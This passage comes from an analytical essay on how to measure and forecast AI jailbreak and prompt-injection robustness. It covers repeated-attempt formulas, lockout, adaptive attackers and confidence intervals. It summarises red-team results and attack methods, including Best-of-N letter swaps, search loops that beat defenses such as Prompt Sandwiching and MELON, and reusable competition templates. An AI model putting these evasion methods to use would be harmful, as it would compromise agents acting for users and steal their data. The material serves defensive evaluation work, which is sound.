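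That simpler method estimates a separate success rate for each request, applies 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup> to each and averages the results, rather than applying the formula once to an average *p*. Its predictions tend to be too low because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. If the true probability of success is 0.5 percent per attempt, all 100 attempts will fail about 61 percent of the time, but at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. According to one judge, ADV-LLM, one of the jailbreak methods, broke 75.2 percent of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. The simpler method predicted 63.4 percent, and the anchored estimator predicted 74.3 percent.

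The anchored estimator's largest error was about six points, for a method that was predicted to break 82.5 percent of requests and broke 88.6 percent. An owner who relied on that prediction would have underestimated the risk. All 12 combinations had attack success rates above 70 percent at 1,000 attempts, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts for strong defenses, where a tester might see only a handful of successes. A fitted α describes one set of requests with one attack, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that the forecast may change if the requests do.

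The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write strings of characters that make another model comply. With a single attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded more often than a much cruder method that randomly swaps letters or changes their capitalization. By 15 attempts the cruder method was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6 percent of the requests, compared with 75.2 percent for ADV-LLM. Presumably ADV-LLM works well on some requests and hardly at all on others, while random changes have at least a small chance on nearly all of them. A developer who tested each attack only once per request would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the bigger threat.

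The ranking of defenses can also change with the number of attempts. In Anthropic's chart for Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are practically tied at one attempt, with attack success rates of 12.5 and 12.6 percent. At a hundred attempts, the rates are 92.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 87.8 percent for GPT-5.1.

Errors by the judge accumulate over attempts just as successes do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly labels a harmless response as a success with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>K</sup>. Against a defense that never fails, a judge that mislabels 1 percent of harmless responses would have a 63 percent chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts.

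Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, measured how much judges affect measured jailbreak success rates. They reran the judge up to ten times on jailbreaks against five open models and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 setups, compared with using a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness. Part of the evaluation used only ten prompts, so the sizes of the drops are rough. Requiring ten harmful verdicts also discards some real successes that the judge missed once.

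### Earlier work on repetition and rare behavior

The crude method of changing letters comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to a harmful request and tries up to *N* versions, stopping at the first that works. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Because it often takes many samples, they looked for a way to predict its success from fewer, and found that the success rate followed

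−log(ASR) = *aN*<sup>−b</sup>

fairly well across many models, for text as well as other kinds of input. With this curve they forecast the attack's performance from a tenth of the samples. Feng and colleagues show that their own formula becomes nearly the same when the success rate is close to 100 percent, with *b* playing the part of α. What had been a pattern in the data thus has a possible explanation in the uneven difficulty of the requests.

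Even in 2024, the success rate for some models, including GPT-4o, seemed to rise slightly faster than the fitted curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that there is a clean power law and attributes a later speed-up, reported by other researchers, to the limited size of the test sets. In a set of 159 requests, once only the hardest few remain unbroken, the unbroken share falls exponentially, as in the independence formula, rather than as a power of *N*. A larger set would include harder requests and delay this shift, so the speed-up need not reflect any change in the model's behavior.

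*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds the condition that the *N* attempts must differ, either because the attack varies the prompt or because the target responds with some randomness. A tester who sends the same text 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer has made only one attempt. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by *N*. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every response was new.

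When the attempts differ, a tester who has stored *M* responses to a request, *k* of them successes, can calculate the success rate for a smaller number of attempts, *n*, without a Beta distribution. The chance that *n* responses drawn at random from the stored ones include a success is exactly 1 minus the share of possible draws that contain none of the *k* successes. The tester needs a model only to estimate the rate for more than *M* attempts.

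Developers face a related problem before a release, because they can test a model on perhaps a few thousand queries and users then send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behavior, which they call the elicitation probability. This can reveal risk even if the behavior never appears in the test, since a probability of one in 10,000 is much higher than one in a billion. They then use extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the largest elicitation probability will grow with the number of queries. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly peaks.

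The two methods concern opposite ends of the distribution. Over many attempts at the same targets, the outcome depends on how many of the targets are nearly unbreakable, which α describes. When millions of people use a model, the first failure will probably come from one of the few queries most likely to cause it, and Jones and colleagues try to estimate how likely those queries are to cause a failure. Their forecast assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and they hope that past usage will be representative for many kinds of risk. That assumption is less reliable for attackers, who deliberately look for unusual queries. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability after release, so that the developer can see when a model is getting close to an unwanted behavior and update the forecast.

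### What lockout changes

In all these calculations, the only consequence of failing is that the attacker has to try again. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get as many attempts as its testers, because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Suppose the provider of a chatbot detects each failed jailbreak with probability *d* and closes the account immediately. Let *S* be the chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start, again with chance *S*. Therefore

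*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*,

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.1, *S* is about 9 percent. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed, so even a detector that misses nine failures out of ten helps a lot. Detecting half the failures would lower *S* to about 2 percent, while detecting one in a hundred would leave it at about 50 percent. When *p* and *d* are both small, *S* depends almost entirely on their ratio, so doubling the detection rate lowers *S* about as much as halving the success rate.

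Lockout helps less if the attacker can open new accounts. With *m* accounts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *S*)<sup>m</sup>, which is about 62 percent for ten accounts and 90 percent for 24. On average, the attacker needs about 11 accounts, each lasting about nine attempts. The total is 100 attempts, exactly the average without detection, so lockout does not change the number of attempts needed. It only adds the price of 11 accounts, which is close to nothing if an account requires only an email address and much more if it requires a verified identity.

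Repeated use also makes honest users more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag. A provider that closed accounts at the first flag would lose many of its most active customers. It could wait for several flags or have a person review them, but either would give attackers more attempts.

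Locking accounts after repeated attempts suits jailbreaks better than prompt injection, because a jailbreaker uses their own account while a prompt injection targets the victim's. If the developer closed the victim's account because someone kept sending it malicious emails, the attacker would have succeeded in cutting off the victim's access. The developer can block the sender instead, but a new email address is even easier to get than a new account. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that a determined misuser with unlimited attempts could probably get what they want eventually, but that Anthropic would likely notice at some point. When a user allows an outside attacker unlimited tries, Mowshowitz advises planning to contain the damage.

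### One target or many

An attacker who will accept any target succeeds much more often than the rates for individual targets suggest. Feng and colleagues show that if the attacker picks a new target at random for every attempt, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>, where *p* is the average success rate over all targets. The attacker no longer repeats attempts on hard targets. At the rates for Opus 4.5, a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen scenario succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. If the scenarios in use vary as much as those in the benchmark, one attempt at each of a hundred randomly chosen scenarios would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time.

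The mass mailer, who sends one message to 100,000 users of the mail assistant, is such an attacker. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the average is 100 victims, but the spread around that average depends on whether the outcomes for different users are independent. If they are, somebody almost certainly loses data. If the text works either on everyone or on no one, there is a 99.9 percent chance of no victims and a 0.1 percent chance of 100,000. Both cases have the same attempt-level rate and the same average, so the owner cannot tell from either figure whether to prepare for regular small losses or for a rare disaster.

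The lockout formula assumes that attempts come one after another, so that detecting an early failure prevents later attempts. If the 100,000 copies arrived one at a time, and the developer could block the text everywhere after the first detected failure, then with *d* = 0.1 and independent outcomes the average number of victims would be *p* / ((1 − *p*)*d*), or about 0.01. But the mass mailer sends every copy within an hour, before anybody closes the sender's account. Deleting unread copies would still help, but if the assistants have already read 60,000 copies, about 60 users have lost data. Detection also can't help if the text works on everyone, because there are no failed attempts to detect.

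Some attackers don't need to send anything to their targets. Anthropic notes that a single malicious instruction on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose particular users. Each agent that reads the instruction counts as an attempt, and the attacker may have no account for the developer to close.

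## What adaptive attackers do to a measured failure rate

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that each target's chance of failing stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from failed attempts raises that chance. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this effect by having language models attack one another. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts to make the defending model break a rule of its task, for instance by revealing a password. When the attacker could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them, it succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. When it started afresh each time, with the same number of attempts, it succeeded in none.

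A defense's failure rate depends on the attacker, so it can be written as *r*(*D*, *A*), the rate at which attacker *A* defeats defense *D*. A test measures this rate for the attacker the tester happened to use, but the system's owner wants to know it for future attackers. Since 2025, several teams have measured how much the two rates can differ.

### How an attack adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to improve the next candidates. The attacks differ mainly in how they produce the candidates.

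Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which change to the input would make the attacker's desired answer more likely. They work very well against image classifiers, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. They work less well against language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and a small change of wording can shift the model's behavior unpredictably. GCG, a gradient method for text, needs a copy of the model and typically 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a 20-token attack string.

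Search methods need only the target's responses. A language model rewrites the most successful attempts so far, and the program keeps the rewrites that do better. Reinforcement learning retrains the attacking model after each round so that it produces more of whatever has worked. Human attackers also build on what has worked, and they can invent approaches that no program has tried.

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, for 945 trials in all. The first attempt succeeded in none of the trials against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1.0 percent of those against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, the attackers had succeeded in 7.9 percent of trials against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the attempts ran out. Repetition alone would have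 produced some of this increase, but attackers without memory never succeeded in the three scenarios where Jain and colleagues tested them.

Memory helps the defender too. In the main experiment, every attempt opened a new session, so the defending model had no record of earlier attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 trials against a defender without that history and in 17 of 54 against one that was given the whole exchange. An email assistant that starts afresh with every message lacks this protection.

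### Published defenses under adaptive attack

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed collection of known attacks or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed and tuned it against that defense.

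| Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimized against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
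| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers that flag suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second, disguised run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

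Static attacks in a standard test had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The numbers do not rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own test procedure and used different attacks.

The successful attacks show why the defenses failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to the model, so the search program found texts that presented the malicious action as a necessary first step to fulfilling it. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of genuine mail.

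MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about it. After the agent has acted, MELON runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user. The search program succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON. When given the published description and code, it found texts that took effect only in the first run. Its success rate rose to 95 percent, so keeping the design secret would have lowered the rate by 19 percentage points.

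Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69 percent. Hundreds of people competing for days or weeks are hard to compare with one program, but the result shows that someone in a large group can break a defense that withstands a good automated attack.

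These results do not establish what resources the attacks require. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defense works at all. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day. An owner who mainly expects opportunists might still want such a defense, since it would stop everyone who only copies and pastes attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are useful in this way.

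*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built on two small open models, using 100 cases in which planted text told the agent to do direct harm or steal data. On the agent built on Vicuna-7B, ordinary attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time without a defense and 12 percent after the model was trained to resist injections. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense on both agents. One detector flagged 61 percent of the ordinary attacks, but only 1 percent of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent on the other.

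The attacker in these tests had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defense. Outsiders do not have that access for commercial models, so the study is better evidence that the weaknesses exist than that a typical attacker would find them.

### Attacks tailored to commercial models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without access to the model's internals. CAISI ran the test in AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments with tools such as email and banking, and described it in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Anthropic's latest version of the model resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, and the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time.

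Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks in the office environment and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the held-back tasks, so it must have exploited something about the model and not only the details of the tasks it was developed on. The attacks also worked in the other three environments.

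The largest body of evidence on human attackers comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

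Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 failed 2.5 percent. Some of these attacks had already beaten the same model, which raises the figures, but much of the increase comes from leaving out attacks that failed. Real attackers can also skip the failed attempts once someone shares or sells an attack that works.

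Skill varied widely among the 464 participants, so their average is a poor estimate of what the best attackers can do. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that pretended the agent was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For most of the competition, successes on each model rose roughly in line with attempts. On several models they suddenly rose faster, and in at least two cases this coincided with the discovery of a widely usable template.

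### Two attackers on the same 40 scenarios

Two attackers are easiest to compare when the models, scenarios and number of attempts stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, makes this comparison for coding agents. Both attackers are versions of Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained the older version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios they had trained on.

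The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. The probes, an added safeguard, inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
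|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 0.09% (5) | 15.76% (35) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 0.39% (11) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 2.05% (18) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 2.42% (20) | 34.09% (39) |

Without probes, the failure rate of Opus 5 was 34 times as high against the stronger attacker as against the older one, that of Sonnet 5 about 65 times as high and that of Fable 5.1 six times as high. No single correction factor would have turned the old figures into the new ones. Opus 5 also fell from the second most robust of the four models to the least robust. The figures for Fable 5.1 partly describe an older model, Opus 4.8, because a safeguard passes many of its requests to that model. If the stronger attacker is the better guide, a customer who had chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 because of the older test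 would have made the wrong choice.

Extended thinking can lower a model's failure rate against one attacker and raise it against another. With thinking, Opus 5 did slightly better against the older attacker, failing 2.68 percent of the time compared with 3.61 percent without it, but slightly worse against the newer, stronger attacker, at 90.93 percent compared with 84.94 percent. Thinking had the opposite effects on Sonnet 5, appearing to double its failure rate against the older attacker, from 0.15 to 0.3 percent, and halving it against the stronger one, from 40.30 to 19.47 percent.

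The probes were still useful against the stronger attacker. They cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by a factor of five, although the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. They made much less difference on Sonnet 5.

The older attacker's 2.68 percent is already higher than the 0.56 percent Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July, on a coding test with the same number of scenarios. The September tests are the first to include answers from the models that take over when a safeguard blocks a request, which may account for the difference. Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in November.

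### When the test is harsher than reality

Anthropic calls the threat model in these tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets many attempts at each. According to Anthropic, real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts could get them detected. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test, not a forecast of what customers will experience, and plans to use it as its main coding test.

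Detection matters a lot when each attempt has a small chance of success. Suppose a provider notices half of all failed attempts and shuts the attacker out at once. Under the lockout formula, *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), an attacker with a success rate of 2.68 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through before being locked out. At a success rate of 90.93 percent, the chance is about 95 percent, because there are few failures to notice. With the probes, the success rate is 18.21 percent and the chance of getting through is about 31 percent. These figures are rough because they apply an average rate to every attempt. An attack that Shade refined over 200 attempts may also have started much weaker, and Anthropic does not give a separate rate for first attempts.

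Real attackers can practice only on systems they can access. Anyone can buy access to a commercial coding agent, point it at a public software project and try planted comments until one works. The attacker still won't know the victim's exact request and settings, but the CAISI attacks worked on tasks and in environments that the red teamers had not used to develop them. This suggests that practicing on the right model matters more than knowing the exact setup. That test involved one model from 2024, and its four environments came from the same framework, so attacks could transfer less well to a real company's systems.

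Practicing on a different model is much less useful to attackers than practicing on the target. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks without changes. The inputs succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12 percent against the other two. Success on a different model also depended on which model the inputs had originally beaten. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model.

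Anthropic's objection is therefore strongest for a system built on a model that outsiders cannot use, or protected by a filter they cannot query, especially if someone investigates failed attempts. It is weaker for a product with open registration, such as the mail assistant. Even the mass mailer could practice on their own account and then send 100,000 users a text that has already worked once. The provider has the best chance of catching such an attacker during practice, but an account that receives hundreds of planted instructions might also belong to a customer who is testing the product's security.

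The test is also milder than reality in some respects. Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models, while a real attacker can practice on the current one. Automated attackers also miss some kinds of attack, and Jain and colleagues point out that a language model may refuse to write certain attacks. Their three attacking models together found 25 distinct successful inputs against Opus 4.6, compared with 15 from the best single attacker. The three together had three times as many trials, so the variety of attackers explains only part of the difference.

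### What a measured rate bounds

Let *R*(*D*, *B*) be the highest success rate that any attacker with budget *B* could achieve against defense *D*. The tester's attacker is one of those attackers, so

*r*(*D*, tested attacker) ≤ *R*(*D*, *B*),

apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. A measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same budget could do. To serve as an upper bound on what will happen in use, it needs the further assumption that no real attacker will do better than the tester did. The older coding test gave no sign that this assumption was wrong by a factor of 34 for Opus 5.

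The competition results that Dziemian and colleagues report are not a reliable upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, although the paper describes them as one. The reported rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including beginners' attempts and the ones experts made while developing a working attack. Participants had unusual advantages, because they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But a skilled attacker with the same advantages and a finished template should do better than the average.

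An average over scenarios can also hide a high failure rate in one of them. Jain and colleagues ran extra trials on two scenarios in which the models had differed sharply. In one, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret from its session in 30 of 60 trials, but got Gemini to do so in only 3. In the other, they tried to get a paper accepted with forged reviewer scores or similar claims of authority, which worked on Gemini in 26 of 60 trials and never on Opus. An attacker who wants a secret and knows about this weakness has about a 50 percent chance against Opus, whatever its average over all 21 scenarios.

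An owner who wants to forecast losses needs a failure rate averaged over the attackers who will actually come. Suppose 99 of every 100 attacks are copies of published ones that succeed 1 percent of the time, and one is an adaptive attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The overall rate is 1.9 percent, close to the 1 percent that a test with published attacks would measure. But the adaptive attacks cause almost half of the breaches, and probably the more expensive ones if skilled attackers choose valuable targets. The mix can also change quickly, because an adaptive attack becomes a published one as soon as somebody posts it.

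Testing a defense against a fixed set of known attacks takes little effort, and a high failure rate proves that the defense is weak, since anyone can copy those attacks. A low rate mainly shows that the defense stops attackers who only copy. Nasr and colleagues argue that no attack test can prove a defense robust, and that the best a developer can do is try hard to break it and fail. A failed attempt is stronger evidence of robustness the harder the developer tried.

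## What a red-team test can establish statistically

A red-team test ends with a count, such as six successes in 200 attempts. The measured success rate is 3 percent, but another 200 attempts by the same attacker might produce four successes or nine. Standard formulas turn this count into a range of plausible rates, but they work only if the attempts are independent and correctly judged. Red-team tests often don't fully meet either condition.

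### From a count to a range of rates

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>.

This is the binomial distribution. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses it to work back from the observed number of successes, *k*, to a range for *p*. To find the upper limit, the tester raises *p* until the probability of *k* or fewer successes falls to 2.5 percent. To find the lower limit, the tester lowers *p* until the probability of *k* or more successes falls to 2.5 percent. For six successes in 200 attempts, the limits are about 1.1 and 6.4 percent. "95% confidence" means that, over many tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

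In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 harmful prompts succeed, and the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Common collections contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40. With 150 prompts for each of two systems, a tester would miss a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 percent more often than not. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes nearly 400 prompts per system. Beyer and colleagues warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and future prompts may differ from those in the test.

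When no attempt succeeds, only the upper limit matters. The tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The solution is therefore close to

*p* = 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean attempts bound the rate near 3 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a bound of 1 percent takes 299 clean attempts.

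If the true success rate of attacks were 3 percent or more, a test of 100 attempts would record no successes at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3 percent also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so a test with no successes does not by itself establish that this probability is 95 percent.

### What 6,000 failed emails establish

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that none of the 6,000 attempts in June's public mail-assistant challenge leaked the secret. By the rule of three, the success rate is below about 0.05 percent. That would be a strong result if the 6,000 emails were independent and typical of the attacks a real assistant will face.

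The emails were not fully independent attempts. Fernando Irarrázaval, who ran the challenge, described its first three days in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026). By then 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails, and one of them had sent 20 variations in four minutes. A single agent read them all. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also started skipping emails that looked like injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Later senders therefore often faced an agent that already expected attacks, while an ordinary assistant might see one malicious email among a week of genuine mail.

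Counting people instead of emails avoids part of the problem. With about 2,000 participants and no success, the share of such people who could get the secret is below about 0.15 percent. Attackers who know a technique that always works could still be rarer than that. If one attacker in 2,000 knows one, a random group of 2,000 would include no such attacker 37 percent of the time, and the challenge would end as this one did. That attacker's emails would then succeed every time, and other people could copy them.

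The participants were also volunteers who had heard about the challenge online. According to Irarrázaval, most of them made one-shot attempts, and a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. The challenge therefore did not sample the persistent attacker who spends three months on one executive. It also did not sample attackers with a different goal, which matters because the agent's instructions named the file with the secret and declared it off limits, whereas a user's contracts and payroll files usually carry no such warning. Willison cautions that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail.

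The bound of 0.05 percent therefore holds only for more emails like these, sent by people like these to the same agent.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of agents that use a web browser. Testers developed attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models, making ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with auto mode, which combines the probes described earlier with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. None of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

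If all the attempts were independent, the rule of three would bound the success rate at 3/1,100, or about 0.3 percent. But the ten attempts at each scenario use the same task and web page. If they always succeeded or failed together, nine of the ten would add no information. The test would then be equivalent to 110 independent attempts, and the bound would be 3/110, or about 2.7 percent.

In the same test without safeguards, successful attempts clustered by scenario. Of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded, all within ten scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios.

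Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0, every attempt counts in full. With ρ = 1, each scenario counts once.

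The design effect for the browser test depends on how the 29 successes were divided among the ten scenarios. It is about 2.8 if they were spread as evenly as possible and about 7.3 if they were as concentrated as possible. The 1,100 attempts therefore gave as much information as roughly 150 to 400 independent ones. If attempts cluster to the same degree when auto mode is on, the absence of successes there puts the upper bound on the success rate between roughly 0.75 and 2 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the safeguards may change which attempts succeed together.

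Part of the clustering has a known cause. In about 11 percent of the attempts without safeguards, a classifier for cyberattacks handed the session to an older model, Opus 4.8. Roughly one in six of those attempts succeeded, accounting for 20 of the 29 successes. When no substitute model was used, fewer than one in 100 attempts succeeded. The overall rate of 2.64 percent averages two very different rates, and an attacker who knows how to trigger the handover can expect the higher one.

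The same handover makes another result hard to interpret. In the coding test with the older attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those requests succeeded. The classifier had already removed most of the requests based on how they looked, so the 369 that remained are not a random sample of the attacks. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.8 percent on the success rate, but that bound does not apply to the attacks the classifier removed.

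Anthropic's team curated the 110 scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the situations users will face. The scenarios may be harder than average, which would make the bound conservative, or they may omit some kind of page on which the agent is weak.

Clustering also affects tests by human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82 percent of attempts on tool-using agents succeeded in the Gray Swan competition, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96 percent. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow, but the competition had only 464 participants, and they reused texts that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed character still counted as a new attack. They also identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with minimal changes. For four of the five, one person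 had contributed every attack. Another 464 people could easily produce a rate outside the published interval.

### Comparing two small counts

Buyers and developers often want to know which of two models is safer. In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts on each model across 14 scenarios. Without the probes, two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07 percent) and five against Opus 5 with extended thinking (0.18 percent), so Opus 5 looks two and a half times as vulnerable.

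If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes would be as likely to come from one model as from the other, like a coin toss. Seven tosses split five to two, or more unevenly, about 45 percent of the time, so Anthropic describes the difference as indistinguishable from noise. If the true rates were exactly the measured ones, a tester would need about 17,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

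The ranking of the two models reverses when success rates are calculated by scenario. The two successes against Fable 5.1 came in two different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 came in the same one, so these results could support either ranking.

Small counts are also weak evidence that two rates are equal. On the latest Gray Swan benchmark, one of 1,653 attempts succeeded when an older model answered in place of Fable 5.1, and four of 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 itself answered. Anthropic calls the two rates, 0.06 and 0.07 percent, comparable and concludes that switching to the older model does not reduce robustness on this benchmark. But the exact interval for one success in 1,653 extends to 0.34 percent, so these results don't rule out the older model being several times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1.

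### Thousands of copies of one attack

A developer who reports that a defense blocked 10,000 attacks seems to have excellent evidence, since the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03 percent. If the attacks are rewordings of 20 basic tricks, and rewording makes little difference to the outcome, the developer has really made about 20 independent attempts. Twenty clean attempts only bound the rate near 14 percent. (The exact formula gives 13.9 percent, while 3/*n* gives 15, because the approximation is less accurate for small *n*.)

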